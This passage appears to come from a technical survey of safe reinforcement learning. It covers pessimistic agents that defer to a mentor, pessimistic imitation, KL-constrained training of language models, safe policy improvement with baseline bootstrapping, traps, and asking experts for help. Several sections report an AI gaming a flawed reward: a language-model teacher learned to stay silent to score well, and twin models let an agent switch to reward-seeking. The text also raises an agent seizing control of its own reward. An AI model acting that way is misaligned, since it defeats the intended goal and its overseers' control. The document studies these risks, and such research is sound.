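If w(μ) starts at 0.01, the reply gains a factor of 90. It gains far more if the true model starts with a tiny weight, as it would if its program were thousands of bits long. But watching the mentor doesn't change c_E, because μ and μ_E predict the same observations until E happens. An event that takes 80 more bits to describe requires about 10²⁴ times as much pessimism, however long the mentor has been in charge. A program that recognises a complicated catastrophe would probably need many more than twenty bits.

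The agent treats unprecedented events that are harmless or welcome like catastrophes. A new cure for a disease, like a new poison, has a twin model in which rewards stop. Some unprecedented events, such as the arrival of step 1,000, are unavoidable. If the agent has kept the model in which rewards stop at that step, every action then has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent defers. The next positive reward refutes the model. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent defers for this reason only finitely often. Similarly, if rewards continue after the mentor causes E, they refute μ_E, which then no longer stops the agent from causing E.

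### When the mentor takes the last step

The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Suppose the agent lights a fuse at step 10, making an explosion at step 15 unavoidable. At step 15, every action has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent defers, and under the theorem the explosion counts as the mentor's. The agent has a reason not to light the fuse, because the twin model predicts no reward after step 15. But the pessimistic value of lighting it is low but not zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The designers could apply the theorem to a different event, "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to an explosion", but that event is harder to recognise and may fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

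Cohen and Hutter give an example, for another purpose, in which this happens. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, so it averages 3/4. They use the example to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent doesn't become indistinguishable from its mentor. Whatever β is, in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, by a margin that doesn't vanish. This makes the agent more useful, since it improves on its mentor where the evidence is clear.

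Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% certain that someone is favouring heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen, but with the agent in charge it happens with probability 1. This is compatible with the theorem on precedent because, when β is high, the mentor almost certainly makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, after the agent has made most of the earlier choices that led up to it.

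### The objection to robust Markov decision processes

Cohen and Hutter object that robust MDPs require observations of every state, including the failures. This is fair if the uncertainty set has the same small radius everywhere, since a car manufacturer might then need thousands of samples of each action in cars that are already skidding. But the radius can depend on the data, as the penalty does in pessimistic value iteration, published later in 2020. That method's guarantee requires data on only one good policy, so a crash-free log of careful driving is enough to guarantee a policy nearly as good as the careful driver's, if the other assumptions hold. The method's floor of zero on values serves the same purpose as the twin model μ_E, as does MOReL's inescapable "unknown" state.

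The other part of Cohen and Hutter's objection still applies. The offline guarantees assume that the environment is an MDP with known states or features and that it behaves in deployment as it did when the data were collected. Cohen and Hutter argue that in a complex environment an agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. If the environment can change, an action that the mentor once took safely in some state may no longer be safe there. Their world-models depend on the whole history, so they can represent an action that was safe until last week but isn't now. Later offline theory has therefore removed the need to observe failures, but only in a much narrower class of environments.

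### Too slow to run, and perhaps too cautious

Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation, which they say is tractable only if the class of world-models is very simple. Their planning algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon that depends on γ. With γ = 0.9 and an error tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁴ such sequences, or about 5 × 10³⁹, and the algorithm has to evaluate them under every world-model the agent has kept.

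The algorithm also differs from the agent's definition, which evaluates each policy against a single worst model for the whole future. The algorithm takes a new minimum at every step, so the worst model can change in the middle of a plan. The two calculations give the same value for rectangular sets, but a set of whole world-models is generally not rectangular. The step-by-step calculation can then give a lower value, as in the example of the pumps at two sites. The safety argument still holds, because an action that causes E has a value of zero under both calculations, but the agent may defer more often than the definition requires.

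A faster approximation wouldn't settle whether the agent is useful. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, questioned its usefulness in a comment on Cohen's February 2020 announcement of Cohen and Hutter's results on the AI Alignment Forum. Shah agreed that keeping AI systems from taking extreme actions in new situations might, in a sense, be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. But he doubted that a method that ignores what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He had the same doubt about impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. He wrote that the agent might end up always deferring if β were high enough for safety.

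The probability that the agent defers tends to zero for every β below 1, so it can't defer forever at a constant rate. But without a known rate for that decline, the agent could keep deferring for longer than anyone would be willing to run it. Cohen conceded in the announcement that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

The required values of β strengthen Shah's case. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any regularity it can establish with more than 99% confidence. They think people very often miss such patterns, so the agent could outperform a human mentor. But the event with 20 extra bits required a β of about 0.9999999999, and people miss far fewer patterns that their observations support at odds of ten billion to one. The bound gives a sufficient level of pessimism, but less may be enough.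 Cohen expects that much lower values would keep an agent from seizing control of its own reward, though he offers an intuition for this and no proof.

### From pessimism about value to pessimism about the mentor

An imitator tries only to act as its demonstrator would, giving up the chance of outperforming a human in exchange for a different guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that applies the worst case to action probabilities instead of values. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability any of them assigns it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and asks for help with probability 0.1.

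This changes what happens in cases like the coin example. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of an event under the imitator in terms of its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, so it no longer matters who takes the last step. They also show that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite over all time. The expected number of requests over T steps therefore grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so a run a thousand times as long needs at most about a hundred times as many requests. The corresponding result for the 2020 agent gives no such limit.

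The imitator's test was a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There were about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which brought a request from a client, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The true demonstrator was one of the candidate models, so the test doesn't show what happens when it isn't.

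In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used the pessimistic imitator to address a weakness in the training of language models. Developers often train a model for reward while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a base model that predicts human text. If the base model gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000, switching to it adds only log(1,000), or about 6.9, to the divergence, even if no human would behave that way.

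The theorem again uses twins. Each model of the human has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until an unprecedented event E and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. In the 2020 paper, such a twin protected the agent because the agent took the worst case over its models. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models instead, so the twin keeps its weight in the average and a reward-seeking agent can exploit it. After a simple unprecedented event, the agent can therefore pursue nearly maximal reward while diverging little from the imitator.

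Cohen and colleagues trained a policy built on Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. With a limit of 20 on the divergence over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies then received a neutral score of 0.5. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations 89% of the time. The experiment shows that training can amplify a simple behaviour that human teachers wouldn't adopt. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, in which policies are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple for a different reason.

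As a remedy, they propose measuring the divergence from the pessimistic imitator. If the true model of the human is in the plausible set, the lowest probability that the set gives an action is never above the human's own, so an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They couldn't test the remedy because no one yet knew how to approximate the imitator with practical computing. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but they hesitated to recommend one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

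### Counting the cost of irreversible mistakes

Another line of work replaces the set of world-models with assumptions about how the agent generalises. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. A payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were not catastrophic, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking can go to zero.

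The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward and removes the flaw they found in the earlier guarantees. It measures how far the agent's total reward falls short of what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, following its own path. If the agent wrecks its car early, the shortfall includes everything the mentor would have earned afterwards. Over T steps, the total shortfall and the number of requests to the mentor both grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

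The agent needs a measure of distance between states, but no prior over world-models. What it learned in one state must remain a good guide in nearby ones, and it asks for help when no earlier state is close enough. The guarantee weakens as the number of state dimensions grows. With n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4 million times as many with ten.

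## Guarantees of doing no worse than a baseline or a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent tries not to fall far behind a mentor whom it can consult. Offline researchers have a similar aim, but their learner has only a log and a baseline policy, usually the one that produced the log. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of the new policy ≥ value of the baseline − ζ

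Both values are for the true environment, and the probability is over the random draw of the data. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a log that leads to a policy more than 0.1 worse than the baseline. "Safe" means only this, so a safe policy can still do a lot of harm if the baseline does.

### Comparing policies within each model

Suppose the log leaves two plausible models of the environment, in which three policies have these values:

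| | Baseline | Candidate | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 60 | 61 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 90 | 61 |

The candidate earns 10 more than the baseline in each model, so it is an improvement whichever model is true. A common test still rejects it, because the test compares the candidate's worst case, 60, with the baseline's best case, 80, and those figures come from different models. The test would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because the baseline's worst case, 50, is less than its best case, 80. Ordinary robust planning wrongly picks the cautious policy, which has the highest worst case but earns 19 less than the baseline if model 2 is true.

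Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead

choose the π that maximises [ the minimum over M in U of ( V(π, M) − V(baseline, M) ) ]

The baseline scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If U contains the true environment, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The policy with the best guaranteed improvement over the baseline may have to be random. In one of the paper's examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and equals it in the second, while another equals it in the first and beats it by 1 in the second. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

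The criterion is hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst model is NP-hard even for a fixed candidate policy and an sa-rectangular uncertainty set. The adversary has to make the candidate do badly and the baseline do well in the same model, and a transition that hurts one policy may hurt the other more. If the designer knows exactly where the baseline's actions lead, the baseline's value is a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Their approximate algorithm assumes this. The assumption is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in each state and has a long log, but for a baseline that sometimes takes every action, it amounts to assuming that the model has no errors.

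### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

That last criticism comes from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, who proposed a much simpler method. They pick a threshold N. For every state-action pair with fewer than N samples, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 20, one state might look like this:

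| Action | Baseline probability | Samples | Estimated value | Greedy policy | Bootstrapped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 52 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 41 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy relies entirely on seven samples of C. The bootstrapped policy takes C exactly as often as before, so an error in C's estimate can't make it take C more often. A variant may lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but never raise it, though it loses the guarantee. If C's estimated value were 0.1, the variant would stop taking C and always take B.

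The guarantee for the original rule needs a threshold of

N = 32 V² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

where V is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, V = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is about 33 million samples for each state-action pair where the policy departs from the baseline.

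This figure does not count any improvement that the data show. If the new policy looks better than the baseline by 0.1 in the estimated model, a quarter as many samples are enough, or about 8 million. An earlier bound requires roughly the same number if every state-action pair has to meet it. Bootstrapping has the advantage that rarely tried actions no longer invalidate the guarantee for the rest.

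### What happened with thresholds of 5 to 20

Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments. With the same settings and a threshold of 20, the theorem bounds the loss at about 128 before subtracting any estimated improvement, but no policy in that environment has a value above 1. The evidence that such thresholds are safe is therefore entirely experimental.

Their simplest environment was a grid of 25 squares in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on each, and looked at the average and the worst 1% of these policies. Ordinary planning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies performed very badly, even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that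 their estimates rested on one or two samples. Bootstrapping stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, except that the original rule fell slightly below it with low thresholds and only ten logged episodes.

Robust planning did worse than ordinary planning. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful and the error margins small, and never went to the goal. A method that subtracts a penalty from poorly sampled rewards did very well on average at a setting of 0.003, but it behaved like ordinary planning at 0.002 and, like robust planning, ignored the goal at 0.004.

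The benefit depended on how good the baseline was. In random environments with 50 states, when the baseline was nine-tenths of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, only the bootstrapping methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues still count a policy as good in this setting if it falls below the baseline by half the gap between the baseline and the optimum. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way to the optimum, ordinary planning beat it easily, and bootstrapping was too cautious on small datasets.

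They also trained neural networks to steer a simulated helicopter, using similarity between states instead of exact counts. Standard deep Q-learning performed much worse than the baseline. Bootstrapping improved average performance at any threshold of 1 or more, and performance in the worst tenth of runs at 8 or more. Choosing the threshold from a log alone raises the same difficulty as choosing CQL's α.

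### Tighter bounds and smaller changes

The factor 2^|S| makes the required count grow almost in proportion to the number of states. It is there because an action might lead to any of them. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoid it by splitting each transition into yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Each question involves only one unknown probability. The split adds many artificial states, but their number enters the bound only through a logarithm. With the other settings unchanged, the required samples per pair are:

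| States | Original bound | Two-outcome bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million |

The artificial states are needed only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to build them. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the required number of samples further with a sharper statistical estimate, but it still exceeds 10 million per state-action pair for 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice. So they tested the bounds indirectly, by lowering the experimental thresholds to values that give the same theoretical loss as before. In the grid world, bootstrapping then began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

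A hard threshold also treats 19 samples and no samples alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for each state:

the sum over a of e(s, a) × | π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) | ≤ ε

Here π_b is the baseline and e(s, a) is an error margin that shrinks as 1/√n. If a common action has a margin of 0.2, a rare one has a margin of 1.8 and the budget is 0.5, the policy may move up to 0.25 in probability from the common action to the rare one.

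Their simplest theorem limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), provided that, in the estimated model, every change looks like an improvement when the baseline makes all later choices. In the example with 25 states, a loss of at most 0.1 requires a budget of ε = 0.005. Moving all of the probability from one action to another then takes about 2.7 million samples of each action, moving a tenth takes about 27,000, and moving a hundredth takes 265. Small changes bring small improvements, but they make the theorem usable with realistic logs.

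Nadjahi and colleagues found that budgets between 0.5 and 2 worked best in random environments, which is again far outside the range where the theorem is useful. Their full algorithm also makes repeated changes, and the guarantee then needs an extra assumption about how error margins grow from one step to the next. Wienhöft and colleagues report that this assumption rarely holds. Still, in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, the soft version beat the hard threshold on average and in the worst runs.

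### When nobody has written the baseline down

Bootstrapping needs the baseline's action probabilities. A company can look them up if the baseline is a program, but a doctor's policy isn't on file anywhere. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from how often each action occurs in each state. This adds

( 2R / (1 − γ) ) × √( ( 3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′) ) / (2K) )

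to the possible loss, where R is the largest reward, K is the number of logged episodes and δ′ sets the additional chance of failure. With R = 1, δ′ = 0.05 and the earlier figures, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes. The number of steps in each episode doesn't help. No setting of the algorithm removes the term either, and Simão and colleagues explain why none could. Otherwise a learner could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

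They tested the idea on the helicopter task, with 1,000 datasets of 3,000 steps each. The true baseline averaged 2.27, and a neural network trained to imitate it averaged only 1.47. The rows for an estimated baseline use that network:

| Method | Runs that beat the baseline | Average return | Return at the 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, true baseline | 93% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Hard threshold, estimated baseline | 58% | 2.29 | 1.43 |
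| Error budget, true baseline | 99% | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| Error budget, estimated baseline | 76% | 2.48 | 1.71 |
| Penalty on poorly sampled rewards | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| Double DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Not knowing the baseline reduced performance here, although using even a poor imitation of it worked far better than using no baseline. With 10,000 steps the loss was much smaller, and the methods with an estimated baseline outperformed the true baseline in 97% and 99.6% of runs.

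### How a baseline guarantee differs from a mentor guarantee

Safe policy improvement is a guarantee about average return, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause rare disasters. If a baseline earns 0.5 in every episode, and a new policy earns 0.7 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1% because it causes a disaster, the new policy averages 0.693 and counts as a safe improvement. The experiments above wouldn't reveal these disasters, because their worst 1% are the worst training runs, each scored by its average return. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent limits the probability that the agent is the first to cause a particular event, regardless of how that event affects average return.

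The baseline guarantee gives a definite figure for a finite log. Cohen and Hutter's agent matches its mentor only in the limit, and nobody knows how fast. Their theorem on precedent covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it can require a β of 0.9999999999, just as bootstrapping can require 33 million samples. In both fields, the proofs require settings far from anything people would use. The baseline guarantee has one advantage over the mentor-matching result, which is that it compares the two policies from the same starting state and so includes the full loss from an early mistake, as Plaut and colleagues' bound does.

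Laroche and colleagues describe their algorithm as asking the baseline for help when it is unsure. The baseline is a stored policy, so the algorithm can consult it any number of times, but doing so adds no data. If the log holds seven samples of an action and that is too few, the algorithm will always copy the baseline's probability for that action. When a live mentor takes over instead, the agent sees what happens next and may not need to ask again.

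A live mentor can also look at a situation that the log doesn't contain. A known baseline program will at least return some action there. But if Simão and colleagues' method has to estimate the baseline from counts, it gives every action the same probability in a state missing from the log. In a hospital, this would mean choosing treatments at random for the most unusual patients, for whom a doctor's advice would matter most.

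Neither kind of guarantee stops an agent from repeating the mistakes of its baseline or mentor. If the baseline gives a harmful drug to 1% of patients and the log has too few cases to judge it, the bootstrapped policy will also give it to 1% of patients. The variant that may drop poorly sampled actions can do better, and usually did in the experiments, because the actions a competent baseline rarely takes tend to be bad. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy, the variant lost this advantage and did slightly worse than the original rule. A mentor's mistakes carry over too, because the theorem on precedent covers only the first time an event happens.

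### Why staying close to an imitation is not enough

The Kullback-Leibler penalty that keeps a language model near a base model, which imitates human text, differs from an error budget because it doesn't become stricter where the base model has seen little data. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is optimal under such a penalty:

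probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp( reward of y / λ )

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives some act a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the act earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With λ = 1, training raises its probability to 0.27%. With λ = 0.2 the probability becomes 13%, and with λ = 0.1 it becomes 96%. An act with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so a great deal depends on whether the base model rules out what people never do.

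An imitator trained on finite data can't rule out an act that its human demonstrator never takes. Suppose the imitator gives such an act a probability of 1%. Training makes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, and here it is only 0.01. An agent that always takes the act has a divergence of log(100), or 4.6, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that two policies can both be close to an imitator by this measure and still be infinitely far from each other.

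Their theorem limits the divergence added when the agent switches to reward-seeking behaviour after an unprecedented event. If the twin model that predicts the switch takes 20 more bits to write down than the original model, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, so the switch adds at most about 14 units of divergence. This is added only once, however long the agent keeps seeking reward. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

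In their 2024 experiment, a language model playing a teacher learned to say nothing. It used most of its permitted divergence from the base model on the first few silences. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model also predicted more of them, so further silence added almost no divergence. Agents with a total divergence limit of 10 instead of 20 did this only part of the time, but GPT-3.5 still rated the base model's conversations above theirs in 85% of comparisons.

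A total divergence of 10 is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agents were probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the average divergence per word fell, but empty replies were about as frequent as before under the limit of 10 and more frequent under the limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. The evidence comes from seven training runs with one base model and one reward, and they discarded one run because its agent had learned too little.

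Limiting the total-variation distance instead may make matters worse. The only actions that become more likely are then provably those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human.

Cohen and colleagues propose a repair that measures divergence from the pessimistic imitator. Any policy within a given limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the human, provided the true model of the human is in the plausible set. Sometimes no policy is close enough, and the agent has to stop and ask for help. They accept that the constraint may also keep an agent from reaching the highest levels of performance.

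The repair rules out an act completely only if the human would never take it. If the human would take an act one time in a million, a divergence limit of 1 by itself still lets the agent take it with a probability of about 9.5%.

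## Exploring, holding back or asking an expert

An offline learner can learn only from its log, but an agent that learns while it acts can also try an uncertain action and observe the result. Theorists judge such an agent by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. In many problems, an optimistic agent keeps its regret low.

### Why it pays to try uncertain actions

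In the earlier log, arm A averages 0.70 over 400 samples and arm B averages 0.90 over 4. An online optimist takes the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the average plus the margin, then observes the reward and recalculates. It starts with B, whose upper bound is 2.12. If A's true mean is 0.70 and B's further rewards average only 0.50, B's average falls and its margin shrinks. After at most about 160 more tries, B's upper bound is below 0.70 and the optimist stays with A. It loses about 32 in total reward on those tries, however long it runs, although in a very long run the margins have to widen slowly to stay valid, which adds some more tries. If B's true mean had been 0.90, the optimist would have gained an average of 0.20 per step over taking A.

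The argument for optimism mirrors the one for pessimism. If every arm's true mean lies within that arm's margin, then on each step the optimist loses at most twice the margin of the arm it takes, and that margin shrinks each time it takes the arm. The pessimist loses at most twice the margin of the best arm, which shrinks only when the pessimist takes that arm. Summing the optimist's bounds over T steps with k arms gives a total regret of at most order √(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average loss per step tends to zero.

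*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes how the Rmax algorithm applies this idea to MDPs. Rmax separates the state-action pairs that it can predict accurately from those that need more data. It sends the agent towards the unknown pairs by assuming that they lead to the highest possible reward. MOReL's inescapable "unknown" state is the pessimistic counterpart to this assumption.

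All of this requires that no single try can do too much harm. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that an agent can recover from any error. In bandits, bounded rewards ensure this. In MDPs, theorists usually assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other.

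### A lever with no way back

A trap is a state with low reward that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It can also pull an untried lever, which leads either to a reward of 1 on every step or to a reward of 0 on every step, and it can't undo this choice. Based on its evidence, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the lever leading to the reward of 1.

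| Agent | What it does | Expected total | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Pulls the lever | 600 | 40% |
| Pessimist | Takes the safe action | 500 | 0 |
| Agent with a perfect expert | Pays 10 to learn which kind of lever it is | 790 | 0 |

The last total is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 − 10. The optimist looks better than the pessimist here only because the odds are good. It pulls the lever because the best case is 1,000, so it would also pull a lever with a 1% chance of being good, where its expected total would be 10.

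If the agent could undo the pull after one step, it would lose only 0.5 by pulling a bad lever. It could try the lever and go back if necessary, for an expected total of 799.8, which is more than it gets by asking the expert. If it can't undo the pull, the same mistake loses it 500. The regret argument then fails, because the agent learns that the lever is bad only when it can no longer use the information.

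Without a safe action or outside help, no algorithm can solve this kind of problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two untried actions leads to high reward and the other to low reward, in both cases forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart beforehand, so it can only guess.

The expert's value depends on the fee and on how often the expert is right. If the expert is right with probability r whichever kind of lever it is, and the agent follows the advice, its expected total is 300 + 500r minus the fee:

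| Expert's accuracy | Fee of 10 | Fee of 100 | Fee of 200 | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 790 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| 90% | 740 | 650 | 550 | 4% |
| 80% | 690 | 600 | 500 | 8% |
| 60% | 590 | 500 | 400 | 16% |

At 60% accuracy, following the expert's advice gives an expected 600 before any fee, the same as always pulling the lever, but reduces the chance of ruin from 40% to 16%. It also matters which kind of error the expert makes. With a fee of 10, an expert who wrongly rejects a tenth of good levers but never approves a bad one gives the agent an expected 760 and no risk of ruin, whereas one who wrongly approves a tenth of bad levers but never rejects a good one gives it 770 and a 4% risk.

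Optimism therefore works only if the agent can recover from repeated mistakes. Pessimism requires data that already cover a good policy. If the only familiar action gave a reward of 0.1 per step instead of 0.5, the pessimistic agent would settle for a total of 100. An agent that asks for help needs a competent expert who is available before it pulls the lever.

### Why pessimism alone doesn't correct itself

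Suppose the pessimist in the two-arm example can keep taking arms after reading the log. It takes A, whose lower bound is 0.58. After 1,000 more samples, A's lower bound has risen to about 0.63, while B's is still −0.32 because the agent has recorded nothing new about B. The new samples make the agent more confident in its original choice. If B's true mean is 0.90, the agent loses 0.20 in reward per step, or 200 over those 1,000 steps, and will keep losing at that rate. The optimist lost only about 32 in total from its mistake about B.

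Steier describes an online agent as creating its own coverage by exploring, while an offline agent inherits it. A pessimistic agent that never explores has only its inherited coverage and gathers more data only on what it already does, so it can learn that a familiar action is worse than it estimated but not that an unfamiliar one is better.

A strict pessimist wouldn't pay the expert either. If the lever is bad, asking leaves it with 490 instead of 500, and any fee above zero would also lower its worst case. Asking helps the agent if the lever is good, but a worst-case calculation ignores that gain. An agent that minimised its largest possible shortfall would ask, since never pulling a good lever loses 500 and asking loses at most 10. A pessimistic agent that defers therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent, for example, compares its worst case with a randomly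 drawn estimate of what the mentor would achieve.

### Learners that know what they know

An agent that constantly meets new situations has to work out which of them it can handle alone. Li and colleagues made this a formal requirement called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". For each input it receives, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, perhaps with some noise. The probability of giving even one inaccurate answer must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited, whatever inputs the learner receives. This makes the framework suitable for reinforcement learning, where the agent's own actions influence what it sees next.

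In one of their examples, a bar has 10 regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. There are 1,024 possible groups of customers, so an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. An owner who lists the pairs that fit the evidence can make a prediction whenever they all imply the same outcome. Otherwise the owner says "I don't know", and seeing whether a fight starts eliminates at least one pair, so this happens at most 89 times.

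Chance increases the number. To estimate the probability that a biased coin comes up heads, a learner can say "I don't know" and observe a toss

( 1 / (2ε²) ) × log( 2/δ )

times. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is 738 tosses.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than another learner would make mistakes. Suppose that a situation is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and that the learner doesn't know which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain, and will be wrong at most 41 times. A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰, or a million, times. The guessing learner's only mistakes are to call safe situations unsafe. But it learns from them only because someone tells it afterwards that the situation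 was safe, and an agent that avoids the situation never gets this feedback.

An agent that recognises it doesn't know something must still decide what to do next. Li and colleagues mainly wanted it to explore. In their navigation example, an agent guesses the costs of the roads it hasn't used, settles on a route that costs 13, and never discovers that another costs 12. A KWIK agent recognises that its data don't determine one of the costs on the better route, provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, and tries the route. When the unfamiliar road may be a trap, the same recognition can prompt the agent to ask someone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combine KWIK-style learners with a teacher's demonstrations and the agent's own exploration in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*.

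### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut and colleagues (2024) judge an agent by the product of its payoffs, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round. They require the agent's total regret relative to the mentor, not just its average regret, to tend to zero as the planned number of rounds grows, because small risks compound over many rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because nobody sees the exact probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in x by at most

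L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Even with this assumption, asking at a rate that tends to zero isn't enough in general. Suppose situations are numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. Divide the range into 100,000 equal sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and a coin toss made in advance decides which one. The other action is perfectly safe at the section's edges, but its danger rises to 5 in a million at the middle. The agent can't use an answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

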